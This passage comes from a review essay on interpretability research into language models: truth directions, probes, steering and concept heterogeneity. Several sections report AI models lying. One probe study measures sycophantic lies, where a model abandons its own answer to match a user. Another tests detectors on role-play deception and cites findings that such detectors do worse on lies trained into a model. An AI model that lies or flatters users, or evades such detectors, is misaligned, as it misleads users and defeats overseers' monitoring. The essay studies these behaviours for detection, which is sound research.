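where μ is the average activation for statements on the same topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only for affirmative statements, and for negated ones it points the opposite way.

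The formula shows when a probe will transfer. For affirmative statements, the difference between true and false lies along t_G + t_P, so difference of means finds that direction. For negated statements, the difference lies along t_G − t_P. How well the affirmative probe separates them therefore depends on

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe also works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, it performs at chance on negated statements, and if t_P is longer, it reverses the labels true and false.

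In the twelfth layer of LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on statements joined with "and" or "or" and on German translations, though Bürger and colleagues had used neither to find it. A detector based on t_G, with an adjustment for polarity, correctly classified 94% of the model's clear lies and clearly truthful replies in role-play scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent hides a termite problem.

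Even after Bürger and colleagues removed the two directions, a new probe could separate true statements about cities from false ones, but it failed on other topics. They took this as a sign of topic-specific features that correlate with truth, and claim only that the representation of truth has at least two dimensions.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. In layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. In layer 12 each explained about a third, and in the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. Probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 mislabeled nearly all negated ones, as the formula predicts when t_P is longer than t_G. The same change would explain why the directions in LLaMA-2 were first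 opposite, then perpendicular, then aligned. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional arrangement is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

### Sums, counting and instructions

Poulis and colleagues also compared facts with arithmetic in four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes detected the truth of simple facts in early to middle layers but the correctness of sums only much later, as one would expect if the model retrieves facts but calculates sums. In layer 25, however, a probe trained only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on statements about cities. The model seems to represent the results of these two quite different processes along a similar direction. This is relevant to the heterogeneity hypothesis because it suggests that a common truth direction is compatible with separate ways of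 judging truth.

The probes did worse when the model had to keep track of several things. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model had some information about them that the first probe did not detect. For sums with three operations, even probes trained on such sums often did badly. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer these questions, so the models may have had little knowledge of the right answers for the probes to detect.

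Starting the prompt with "Is the following correct?" also changed the probe directions. For simple facts, they were almost perpendicular to the directions for the same statements without a question. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so the direction seems to depend on whether the model is asked to judge the statement or only to read it.

According to Ying and colleagues, two 2025 papers, one by Hadas Orgad and colleagues and one by Waiss Azizian and colleagues, had already found that probes failed to transfer across tasks and that the truth directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. Those papers may concern a slightly different property. Poulis and colleagues point out that both papers studied whether a model's own answer is correct, not whether a statement in the prompt is true. A model's confidence in its answer could be a useful signal for the first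 and irrelevant to the second.

### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are right. They propose that a model has some directions that mark truth in every domain, some that mark it in only one, and others in between. They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, using five types of truth and two unusual kinds of lying:

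| Domain | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | Judging whether it was wrong to tell a jury the correct information |
| Sycophantic lying | The model drops its own answer to a science question in favor of the one that a user with a PhD prefers |
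| Expectation-inverted lying | A user asks for statements from "a dishonest person", so a true statement counts as the lie |

To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues first asked the model each question without mentioning anyone's opinion. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an expert user and the user's preferred answer. They paired cases where the model switched to the user's answer with cases where the user agreed with the model's original answer and the model kept it.

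Probes scored above 0.95 on the domain they were trained on. Probes for any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on all the domains together, including three existing sets of deceptive replies, did about as well on each domain as that domain's best probe. Ying and colleagues take this to confirm that the model has domain-general truth directions that the narrower probes had missed.

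The labels for expectation-inverted lying are the reverse of the truth, so a probe that always detected literal truth should score close to 0, not the observed 0.55. Asking the model to play a dishonest person seems to have changed its activations so much that the probes no longer sorted statements by truth at all. The joint probe can't be detecting literal truth everywhere either, because to do well on every domain it has to give "Paris is in France" a high score in an ordinary prompt and a low one after the request for dishonest statements. It detects something closer to whether the model is doing what is expected of it.

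Ying and colleagues could explain which probes transferred by comparing their directions. Ordinary cosine similarity was a poor guide, accounting for 56% of the variation in transfer scores (R² = 0.56). They replaced it with a version that gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary a lot:

similarity(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This measure, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, accounted for 98% of the variation. It can differ sharply from ordinary cosine similarity. For example, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, so they appear to disagree. But if the first coordinate of the data has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83.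 It is higher because the probes differ only on the second coordinate, which varies little in the data.

This is a good reason to distrust claims that nearly perpendicular truth directions must be separate. For example, the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements, even though most pairs of probes had an ordinary similarity close to zero.

However, the 98% is less surprising than it looks. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe separates true from false almost perfectly there, any probe with closely matching scores will also do well. The measure also requires a probe trained on the test domain, so it can't predict how well a detector will work on a kind of lie without labeled examples.

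Ying and colleagues also compared assistants with their base models. Probes for other types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistants. They suggest this change may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic, but they didn't test whether it affects behavior. The comparison used a stronger penalty on large probe weights than their main experiment, and in two pairs of Qwen models the change appeared only with the stronger penalty.

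Grammaticality may follow a similar pattern to truth. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon often work on others. At the end of the sentence, probes were on average about 7% more accurate on the phenomenon they were trained on than on others.

### Why a joint probe doesn't prove a shared direction

A single probe can work in two domains that have nothing in common. Suppose that activations have two numbers. In domain A, truth changes only the first number, and in domain B it changes only the second:

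| Statement | Activation | Score on (1, 0) | Score on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, domain A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| False, domain A | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| True, domain B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| False, domain B | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |

A probe trained on A finds the direction (1, 0), which is perfect on A and at chance on B. A probe trained on both finds (1, 1), which is perfect on both. The second probe works by adding up two unrelated signals, even though the model has no common representation of truth. A probe could do the same for ten domains if the model used ten perpendicular directions.

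Success on both domains does show that they don't interfere with each other much. If the second number were +1 or −1 at random for statements in A, the AUROC of (1, 1) on A would drop from 1 to 0.875. But showing that two domains don't interfere much is a far weaker result than showing that they share a representation.

A better test is to leave a domain out of training and try the probe on it. If truth in a third domain changed only a third number, the joint probe for A and B would do no better than chance there. By this test, the five types of truth share something, because a probe for any one of them works on the others. Sycophantic lying fails this test, because the joint probe worked on it only after training on examples of it. The same may be true of other kinds of lie left out of training. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that activation-based detectors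 do much worse on lies that researchers have trained into a model than on lies that a prompt elicits.

Failure to transfer doesn't prove that two domains are separate either. Suppose that t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1) in the formula that Bürger and colleagues use. True affirmative statements are then at (1, 1) and true negated ones at (1, −1), with the false ones directly opposite. A probe trained on affirmative statements performs at chance on negated ones, although t_G works for both. These four points have the same arrangement as those in the table, stretched slightly and rotated by 45 degrees. We could describe either arrangement as two separate truth directions, or as one general direction and a second that depends on the kind of statement.

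We can't tell from the activations for these two kinds of statement which description is better. But t_G also worked on German sentences and role-play lies, and we would have no particular reason to expect that if it were just a sum of two unrelated signals. It would help more to know whether later layers use t_G itself or use the affirmative and negated signals separately.

### Erasing truth

Researchers can also study how domains overlap through concept erasure, which changes activations so that a linear probe can no longer detect a chosen property. Ying and colleagues erased one of the five types of truth at a time and then trained new probes. These probes performed at chance on the erased type but still worked perfectly on the type they were trained on. Some no longer transferred to domains where the earlier probes had succeeded.

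A probe for definitional truth worked almost perfectly on empirical statements, so the model's representations of the two overlap. After definitional truth was erased, a new probe could still detect empirical truth, so the model also has information about empirical truth that doesn't help with definitions. Together, these results are the strongest evidence for the spectrum because they count against both a single truth direction and completely separate ones.

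To estimate how many domains share each part of the activations, Ying and colleagues looked for the smallest set of shared and unshared parts that would reproduce their transfer and erasure results. Parts shared by three to six domains were the largest. Their method penalizes the total size of all the parts, which favors sharing, because one part shared by four domains adds less to the total than four separate parts. The result is therefore stronger evidence that no single part is shared by every domain than that few parts are specific to one domain.

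They also tried to isolate the two ends of the spectrum. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and so on. The first direction they found was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing these general directions and others that several domains shared, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of these worked well on their own domain and were close to chance elsewhere. (The paper is inconsistent about how many shared directions they removed first: the counts in its text add up to 14, while one caption gives 21.)

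Unrelated signals could produce a similar pattern. In the two-number example, removing (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), which classifies every statement in A correctly and every statement in B incorrectly. If ten domains lie on ten perpendicular directions, removing the sum of those directions leaves a probe for each domain that is slightly backwards on the other nine, where its signal is one-ninth as strong as on its own domain. With a little noise, its accuracy on those nine would look like chance. These experiments therefore add less evidence than the transfer between the five types of truth does.

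A direction that separates true from false statements in only one domain may be tracking something other than truth. Gemini, a language model from Google, wrote most of the statements and their false versions, some by swapping in a wrong detail, as in "Captain America's real name is Tony Stark". If many of the false statements about fiction mixed up two characters, a direction for mismatched names would separate true from false statements about fiction but not about logic. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain accidental cues like this.

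Heterogeneity in Machery's sense means having different kinds of information about the same thing, such as prototypes, exemplars and theories. Even if every domain had its own genuine truth direction, that wouldn't qualify, because the directions would divide truths by subject or situation.

### Steering with general and specific directions

If the model's output depended on a general truth direction, steering along that direction should make its answers more truthful. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the difference between the two answers' log probabilities.

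Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's rose by about 5% in the first case and fell by about 7% in the second. These effects are small, and they were largest where the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability, so steering mostly changed the model's confidence rather than correcting its mistakes.

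One explanation is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, like (1, 1) in the table. Steering along it would then also push the model along directions unrelated to the question. This would fit the finding that steering along the direction for sycophantic lying did even more harm than steering along the general one. But factual questions were likely to favor directions from factual data. A fairer test would also measure whether steering along the general direction reduces sycophancy.

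The result also seems to conflict with the large effects that Marks and Tegmark found. This may be because Marks and Tegmark asked the model to label a statement true or false, while Ying and colleagues measured which answer it preferred. Bajwa and Poesio similarly found that, for other properties, steering often changed how a model judged a text but not what the model itself wrote.

### Choosing a direction for each input

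Difference-of-means steering shifts every input's activations by the same vector. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) show that this is the least disruptive way to turn one set of activations into another if both sets have Gaussian distributions that differ only in their means. If a concept's activations form several clusters, a single shift may be wrong for all of them.

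In the two-number example, the average true activation minus the average false one is (1, 1). Adding this to a false statement in domain A moves it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), the position of true statements in domain B. Moving it to the true statements in A would take a shift of (2, 0), and the corresponding shift in B is (0, 2).

Abdullaev and colleagues therefore sort the activations on each side into clusters, match the clusters across the two sides, and give each input a weighted average of the shifts between matched clusters. An activation that belongs 75% to A and 25% to B would get a shift of 0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 2) = (1.5, 0.5).

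*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version. It clusters the outputs of individual attention heads, pairs each cluster of untruthful examples with a cluster of truthful ones, and adds only the direction that best fits the current input. The paper tests this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment".

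Over six models, the better of the clustering method's two variants improved the score by an average of 34%. A method that adds one fixed direction to selected attention heads improved it by 16%, and one that applies the same fixed transformation to every input improved it by 17%. Much of clustering's advantage comes from Gemma 2 2B, where it raised the score from 0.28 to 0.57. Without that model, the average improvements are about 20% for clustering, 6% for the fixed direction and 21% for the fixed transformation. So choosing among several directions clearly beat adding one, but a fixed transformation could do just as well on most of the models.

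Wang and colleagues speculate that the clusters correspond to ways of being truthful, such as confident assertions and careful hedges, so they may not be different kinds of truth. This would fit the results for Llama 2 7B, where the fixed direction increased the share of uninformative answers from 37% to 45%, while clustering reduced it to 15%. As with PRISM, the researchers choose the number of clusters in advance. A version that let the data determine the number in each head, and also dropped the fixed pairing, gave worse results for all six models.

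A single direction can also fail because researchers estimated it badly. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B toward 512 concepts, including fears, moods and kinds of expert. Earlier methods succeeded for fewer than half of them. Taking the activations from a different token near the end of the prompt was enough to raise the success rate for fears from about 10% to about 75%. With further improvements, they could steer about 95% of the concepts, still using one vector per layer for each concept. Truth was not among these concepts, but the result shows that the success of a method with several directions should count as evidence that the model represents a concept in several places only if the method beats the best single vector.

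## Do language models keep different kinds of knowledge about one category?

No published experiment appears to test the heterogeneity hypothesis directly on a language model, though existing experiments each address part of the question. A direct test would separate a model's prototype of dogs from its memories of particular dogs and from its causal knowledge about them. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) applies the hypothesis to artificial systems whose designers decide what kinds of knowledge to include. A language model instead gets its knowledge from training, so researchers have to find out what kinds it has.

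### Typicality

A model with a prototype of birds should treat robins as better examples than penguins. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested this in more than 40 models, using people's ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic studies. When they clustered each model's vectors for the items, the clusters matched the human categories better than chance in every model. Within categories, however, scores calculated from the vectors correlated only weakly with people's typicality ratings, with a rank correlation below 0.2 for most models.

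A model can get the categories right and the typicality wrong because it takes less information to separate birds from furniture than to rank the birds. If "robin" is 3 units from the average of the bird vectors, "penguin" is 2 units away and "chair" is 10, a clustering method will still group "robin" with "penguin", even though "robin" should be closer to the average because robins are more typical birds.

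But the low correlations are weak evidence against prototypes, because they come from static embeddings, the fixed vectors a model assigns to tokens before any layer has processed them. The experiments on factual recall suggest that models add much of their information about a thing in their early layers. A model could therefore have a good prototype of birds that the static vector for "robin" doesn't contain.

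Xu and colleagues categorized objects in two ways, using the vectors from which a model predicts an object's name. The prototype method, which compares an object with a summary of each category, was right for 90.9% and 92.4% of objects in two datasets. The exemplar method, which compares an object with the individual members of each category, was right for 87.5% and 88.6%. Because the researchers did the categorizing, these results show that the vectors contain enough information for either method, but not which one the model uses. Both methods will usually give the same answer anyway when the members of a category are close together.

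The word "exemplar" can also mislead, because *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) uses it differently from Machery. The paper compares the "exemplars" that people and models produce for 187 ordinary Italian concepts, and by this it means narrower kinds of thing, as a beagle is a kind of dog. In Machery's sense, an exemplar is a particular dog, such as Laika. A model that answers "beagle" when asked for a dog may be using its prototype to choose a typical breed.

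Psychologists usually separate the two strategies by fitting a prototype model and an exemplar model to a learner's choices. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) does this for people and for an artificial learner that isn't an ordinary language model. It divides 616 choices into blocks of 56 and, for each of 14 items, compares how often the learner chose a category with each model's prediction. If a model predicts 90% and the learner chose the category 75% of the time, the squared error is 0.15², or about 0.02. The model with the smaller total error fits better. Researchers could do the same with a language model's answers, but they would face the same problem psychologists have with people, because a flexible exemplar model can imitate a prototype model's predictions.

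Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It might be using the shape of the animals' ears or the shape of their pupils. Its answers fit both rules, so researchers can't tell from its behavior alone which one it uses and have to look at what causes the answers.

### What models learn from different kinds of text

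Models read several kinds of text about a category. Some of it makes general statements ("airplanes are fast"), some describes particular airplanes, and some explains when an airplane won't be fast. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, examined what models learn from each kind. They compared how strongly a model expects the word "fast" after five beginnings:

| Beginning of the sentence | What should happen to "fast" |
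|---|---|
| Airplanes with strong engines are | More likely than after the plain statement |
| Airplanes are | The plain statement, for comparison |
| Red airplanes are | About as likely |
| Airplanes with broken engines are | Less likely |
| Slow airplanes are | Least likely |

The score for each beginning is the log probability of "fast" minus the log probability of the most likely next token. Mun and colleagues scored 199 category-property pairs this way in ten Pythia models and two OLMo 3 models, none of them trained to follow instructions.

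Larger models mostly scored the plain statement at least about as high as the one with an irrelevant detail, such as "red". The smallest Pythia model did this for 71% of pairs, and two of the larger ones did it for 95.5%. But the larger models didn't respond well to relevant details. A detail that should strengthen the statement raised its score for 82% of pairs in the smallest model and for only about half in the largest ones. Every model was near chance at giving a lower score when the engines were broken than when the detail was irrelevant. Between 76% and 90% of the time, the models also failed to score "fast" higher after broken engines than after "slow airplanes".

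A prototype with fixed weights would behave roughly this way, since it would include the fact that airplanes are fast but not how their engines affect their speed. Another possible explanation is that "slow" makes "fast" more likely, even where "fast" contradicts the sentence, because the two words often occur near each other. And a model that doesn't use its causal knowledge to finish a sentence may still use it to answer a question about engines.

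To control what a model reads, Mun and colleagues trained small models of 68 million parameters from scratch on children's stories. They added text about two invented categories, the "valins", who are poor, and the "pezzdens", which are fast. Each model in this table read only one kind of text about them:

| Text about the invented categories | Plain statement scores at least as high as one with an irrelevant detail | Strengthening context scores higher than plain statement |
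|---|---|---|
| General statements | 90% | 3% |
| Particular members | 56% | 29% |
| Contexts that matter | 35% | 62% |

A model trained on all the kinds of text did best overall but still got only 51% of the comparisons right. The table supports the idea that different kinds of text produce different kinds of knowledge. It doesn't show that one model keeps them separate, because the other models were each trained on only one kind of text. It is also hard to know how far the result generalizes beyond two categories and such small models.

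### Remembered cases and general rules

A toy model shows the difference between remembering cases and learning a general rule most clearly. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer in 2023 to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The model first memorized its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it got almost all the new ones right. By then it had learned to represent each number as an angle and to add the angles.

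Nanda and colleagues switched off the components that carried out the rule, leaving only the memorized answers, and in another test switched off everything else to isolate the rule. By repeating both tests throughout training, they found that the model built up the rule while it still had the memorized answers, then gradually lost them. Training penalized large weights, which favored removing the memorized answers once they were no longer needed.

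So a transformer can have exemplar-like and rule-like knowledge of the same task, and researchers can separate the two by ablation (switching off parts of the model). But the rule isn't a theory of a category in Machery's sense, and the model kept both kinds of knowledge for only part of its training.

Large models often keep several methods for the same task. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism that puts the sum somewhere around 92 and others that work out that it ends in 95 and that its last digit is 5. Combining these results gives 95. Beckmann and Queloz call these parallel mechanisms and think they are normal in language models. They argue that people need simple rules because their working memory is limited, while a model can use a great many crude ones.

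Parallel mechanisms make heterogeneity more plausible in models, but a model can have them without having different kinds of knowledge about one category. Estimating a sum and finding its last digit, for example, are two methods, and neither is a prototype or a theory. Mechanisms in a transformer add their contributions to the residual stream, and none of them has to produce a complete answer alone. That is closer to Rice's single process than to Machery's separate ones. To decide between these accounts for dogs, researchers would have to check whether the mechanism that uses typical properties can produce an answer without the others.

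### Category membership and similarity

The closest thing to a direct test is *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024), which examines whether models reason from what category something belongs to or from what it resembles. It tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" The word "daxable" is invented, so the models couldn't already know the answer.

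Half the questions were about members of the category and half were about non-members, some similar to the category and some not. For example, a bee is more similar to birds than a penguin is, by a measure based on people's judgments. The models extended the property to members and withheld it from non-members 79% to 90% of the time. But they were more likely to extend it to similar members than to dissimilar ones, as people are.

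Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the activations that carries the judgment "B is a kind of A". They trained a method to find a subspace (a set of directions) that they could copy from one prompt to another to change the answer. For example, copying it from a prompt about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should make the model answer that orchids inherit the property. With the similarity measure based on people's judgments, this worked in 80% to 85% of ordinary cases, but in only 63% to 67% of cases when all the members were dissimilar to the category and all the non-members were similar to it. With a measure based on how people use words, the drop was about 3 to 5 percentage points.

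They conclude that models entangle category membership with similarity. Their results are evidence that the final judgment depends on both, but not that the model stores them together. One mechanism could look up that penguins are birds while another compares penguins with typical birds. If the model adds the results, a subspace that captures the sum will be sensitive to both. To test whether the two are stored separately, the researchers would have needed to find a subspace for each and try to disrupt one without the other. Knowing that a penguin is a bird also isn't a theory of birds, since it leaves out what causes what.

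Some behavioral evidence suggests that language models have causal knowledge about categories. In 2023, according to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about human-made objects and varied different links in the causal chain that gives such an object its function. Problems with the links closest to the outcome affected GPT-4's judgments of what the object was more than problems further back did. Musker and Pavlick hesitated to conclude that GPT-4 builds causal models, and a prototype that weights some features more than others could produce the same pattern. A year earlier, *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) had tested older networks against the philosopher Jerry Fodor's criteria for concepts. The networks met several of the criteria but failed the causal ones.

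### Validity and plausibility

Models also confuse whether an argument is valid with whether its conclusion is true. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the facts are. "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is false. A model needs only the form of the argument to judge its validity, but it needs to know something about dogs to judge whether the conclusion is true.

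Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, constructed 1,280 such arguments. When Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, had to judge their validity without reasoning step by step, its accuracy depended heavily on the conclusion:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

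The researchers measured this bias by averaging the two differences, 39 and 31 points, which gives about 35 points, or 0.35.

The researchers then computed a validity direction, from arguments the model called invalid to those it called valid, and a plausibility direction, from statements it called false to those it called true. In the layers where steering along these directions worked well, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6. The validity direction's similarity to directions for two unrelated judgments was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the plausibility direction could also change the model's verdict on validity, and adding the validity direction could change its verdict on plausibility. Across models and prompts, the bias was stronger when the validity and plausibility directions were more similar.

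Some of that similarity may arise because the researchers grouped arguments by the model's answers when calculating the directions. If the four groups in the table were equally large, 68% of the arguments that the model labeled valid would have plausible conclusions, compared with 33% of those it labeled invalid. The validity direction would therefore partly reflect plausibility even if the model represented the two separately. If the true directions for validity and plausibility were perpendicular and equally strong, this grouping alone would produce a cosine similarity of about 0.48.

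That can't be the whole explanation. When Qwen2.5-32B reasoned step by step, the bias fell from 0.35 to 0.10, so this effect should have almost disappeared. But across the models, Bertolazzi and colleagues found no significant difference in similarity between the two ways of prompting. Another possible cause of the similarity is that "valid" and "true" are similar answers, and the directions come from late layers, where the model is preparing its answer. To rule this out, the researchers could have the model answer with arbitrary words, as Rodriguez and colleagues did in one of their controls, using "chart" and "view" for "yes" and "no".

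Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the bias to 0.07 by adding a vector for the difference between the two tasks. Accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so adding the vector mostly spread the model's mistakes more evenly over the four kinds of argument.

Even if validity and plausibility share a direction late in the model, separate processes could lead to it. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies in which a model's mechanism for logical form works correctly, but mechanisms that respond to content overwhelm it. This fits Machery's idea of separate processes with conflicting results better than it fits the idea of a single muddled concept. Still, validity isn't a kind of knowledge about dogs, so the example concerns heterogeneous ways of judging an argument, not heterogeneous concepts of a category.

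### Is there something that all the tasks share?

Models can define a concept correctly and then misapply it, which Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) called "Potemkin understanding." In one of their examples, a model correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that the word didn't rhyme.

The gap between defining a concept and applying it looks like Machery's first condition for separate concepts, that retrieving one piece of knowledge doesn't make another easier to use. But applying a concept can require skills that defining it doesn't. To complete a rhyme, for example, a model needs to know how words sound, and it learns mainly from written text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that a model may fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability researchers want to test. Definitions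 also aren't one of Machery's three kinds of concept, so the gap doesn't separate any of those kinds from the others.

Language models may not fail the way people do. The abstract of a talk titled *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) suggests that models' pattern of successes and failures is unlike that of any natural system. A person's ability to define a rhyme scheme is good evidence that they can recognize one, but the two abilities may be largely independent in a model.

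Other evidence suggests that different tasks use the same information. Budding describes a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. In the edited model's output, people walking to the tower would also pass the Brandenburg Gate. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported that some of a model's representations are available to many tasks at once, like the contents of a "global workspace" in theories of the human mind.

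Such a representation could be the label in Shea's account of concepts if it leads to information that the model stores elsewhere. If it instead contains the information itself, such as "barks" and "has four legs", it would be closer to a shared prototype. Researchers could test this by removing the representation and giving the model another cue, such as "the animal that descends from wolves". If the model could still say that the animal barks, the information must have been stored elsewhere.

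Even a shared label would be compatible with heterogeneity, as the earlier example of a single dog latent showed.

### The missing test

A direct test would take one category and three kinds of question that are as alike as possible in form:

- *Typicality.* Which is a better example of a dog, a Labrador or a Chihuahua?
- *A known individual.* Which dog orbited the Earth, Laika or Lassie?
- *Causes.* Which dog is in more danger on a hot day, one that can't pant or one that can't bark?

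Researchers would write a few hundred questions of each kind and keep a set on which the intact model answers 90% of each kind correctly. They would use half of these questions to find the features that contribute most to correct answers for each kind. They would set aside features that matter for all three kinds, which might represent the word "dog" or the form of the question. They would then remove each remaining set of features in turn and measure how much accuracy drops on the other half of the questions. Millière and Buckner describe a precedent from grammar, in which erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

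Guessing would give 50%, so the most a model could lose is about 40 points. The numbers in this table are invented, and show the kind of pattern that three of the accounts of human concepts would predict if they were true of models:

| Account | Features removed | Loss on typicality | Loss on Laika | Loss on causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate concepts (Machery, Weiskopf) | Typicality | 30 | 2 | 3 |
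| Separate concepts | Laika | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| Separate concepts | Causes | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Hybrid with functional stable coactivation | Typicality | 30 | 12 | 14 |
| Hybrid with functional stable coactivation | Laika | 10 | 30 | 11 |
| Hybrid with functional stable coactivation | Causes | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Pluralistic hybrids (Rice) | Typicality | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Pluralistic hybrids | Laika | 19 | 20 | 21 |
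| Pluralistic hybrids | Causes | 21 | 19 | 20 |

Shea's account predicts something like the first three rows, plus a large loss on all three tasks when researchers remove the features they had set aside. If concepts are ad hoc, features found with one wording should matter much less with another, so a loss of 30 points might shrink to 8 when researchers rephrase the questions. Löhr's account makes no clear prediction.

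Ablation results could be misleading if some ablations do more damage than others and some questions are more sensitive to damage. For example, a model might have only one store of knowledge, but removing the "causes" features might damage it three times as much as removing the "typicality" features, and questions about causes might be three times as sensitive to damage as questions about typicality. Removing the typicality features might then lower scores by 4 points on typicality and 12 on causes, while removing the causes features lowers them by 12 and 36. The 36-point drop could be mistaken for a specific effect, even though typicality scores also fall more when the causes features are removed (12) than when the typicality features are removed (4).

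Researchers can guard against this by requiring that each task's score drop most when its own features are removed. With one store, the ablation that does the most damage to judgments about causes would also do the most damage to judgments about typicality and to every other task. This is why psychologists value dissociations in both directions. The invented rows for separate concepts and for hybrids both pass this check, so only the smaller losses distinguish them. To interpret those losses, researchers would also have to remove random features that change the activations by the same amount. If that lowers scores by 12 points on every task, the hybrid pattern is only general damage.

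The features that matter for typicality questions may also just be responding to the phrase "better example". Removing them would then hurt answers to typicality questions about cats just as much. Researchers should therefore rephrase every question and repeat the test with another animal. If the answers about cats also get worse, the model may have separate processes for typicality and causes, as Machery expects, but the experiment hasn't shown that it has separate bodies of knowledge about dogs.

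Removing features can also put a model in a state that never occurs naturally. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about studies that damage models to imitate language disorders. Replacing a feature with its average value instead of zero should help, but it doesn't guarantee a natural state. Parallel mechanisms could also hide a real dependence. If two mechanisms can each produce the answer to the question about panting, removing either one alone may not change the answer, so researchers would also need to remove sets of features in combination.

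Searching for each set separately can still turn up many of the same components. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for attention heads whose removal makes a model answer like someone with Broca's aphasia, and separately for heads whose removal mimics Wernicke's aphasia, a different language disorder. Leaving aside ties in the rankings, the two searches had 383 heads in common, compared with 156 expected by chance. A similar overlap between the sets for typicality and causes could mean that one body of knowledge serves both tasks, or that some components matter for almost any answer.

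The Laika question only requires recalling a fact about one dog, so it doesn't show whether the model uses that dog to classify other animals. A stricter test would teach the model about a few unusual dogs and then ask it to classify new animals that resemble them. Rice could also object that the three questions require different abilities, so the stricter test should have the model classify animals in all three tasks.

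A clean result would still not test Machery's second condition, that two concepts can produce conflicting judgments without either overriding the other. Testing it would require cases where the kinds of knowledge support different answers, such as a dog that surgeons have altered to look and sound like a cat. Suppose the intact model classifies the animal as a dog, but classifies it as a cat once researchers remove the features for causes. The model's causal knowledge would then normally override its prototype, which by Machery's criterion would make them two parts of one concept.

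## What may be concluded when a probe or feature fires?

Imagine that a company's customer-service model writes "Your refund is on its way", and a latent labeled "deception" becomes active as it does so. An engineer who notices this could draw four different conclusions:

| Conclusion | What it means in this case | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
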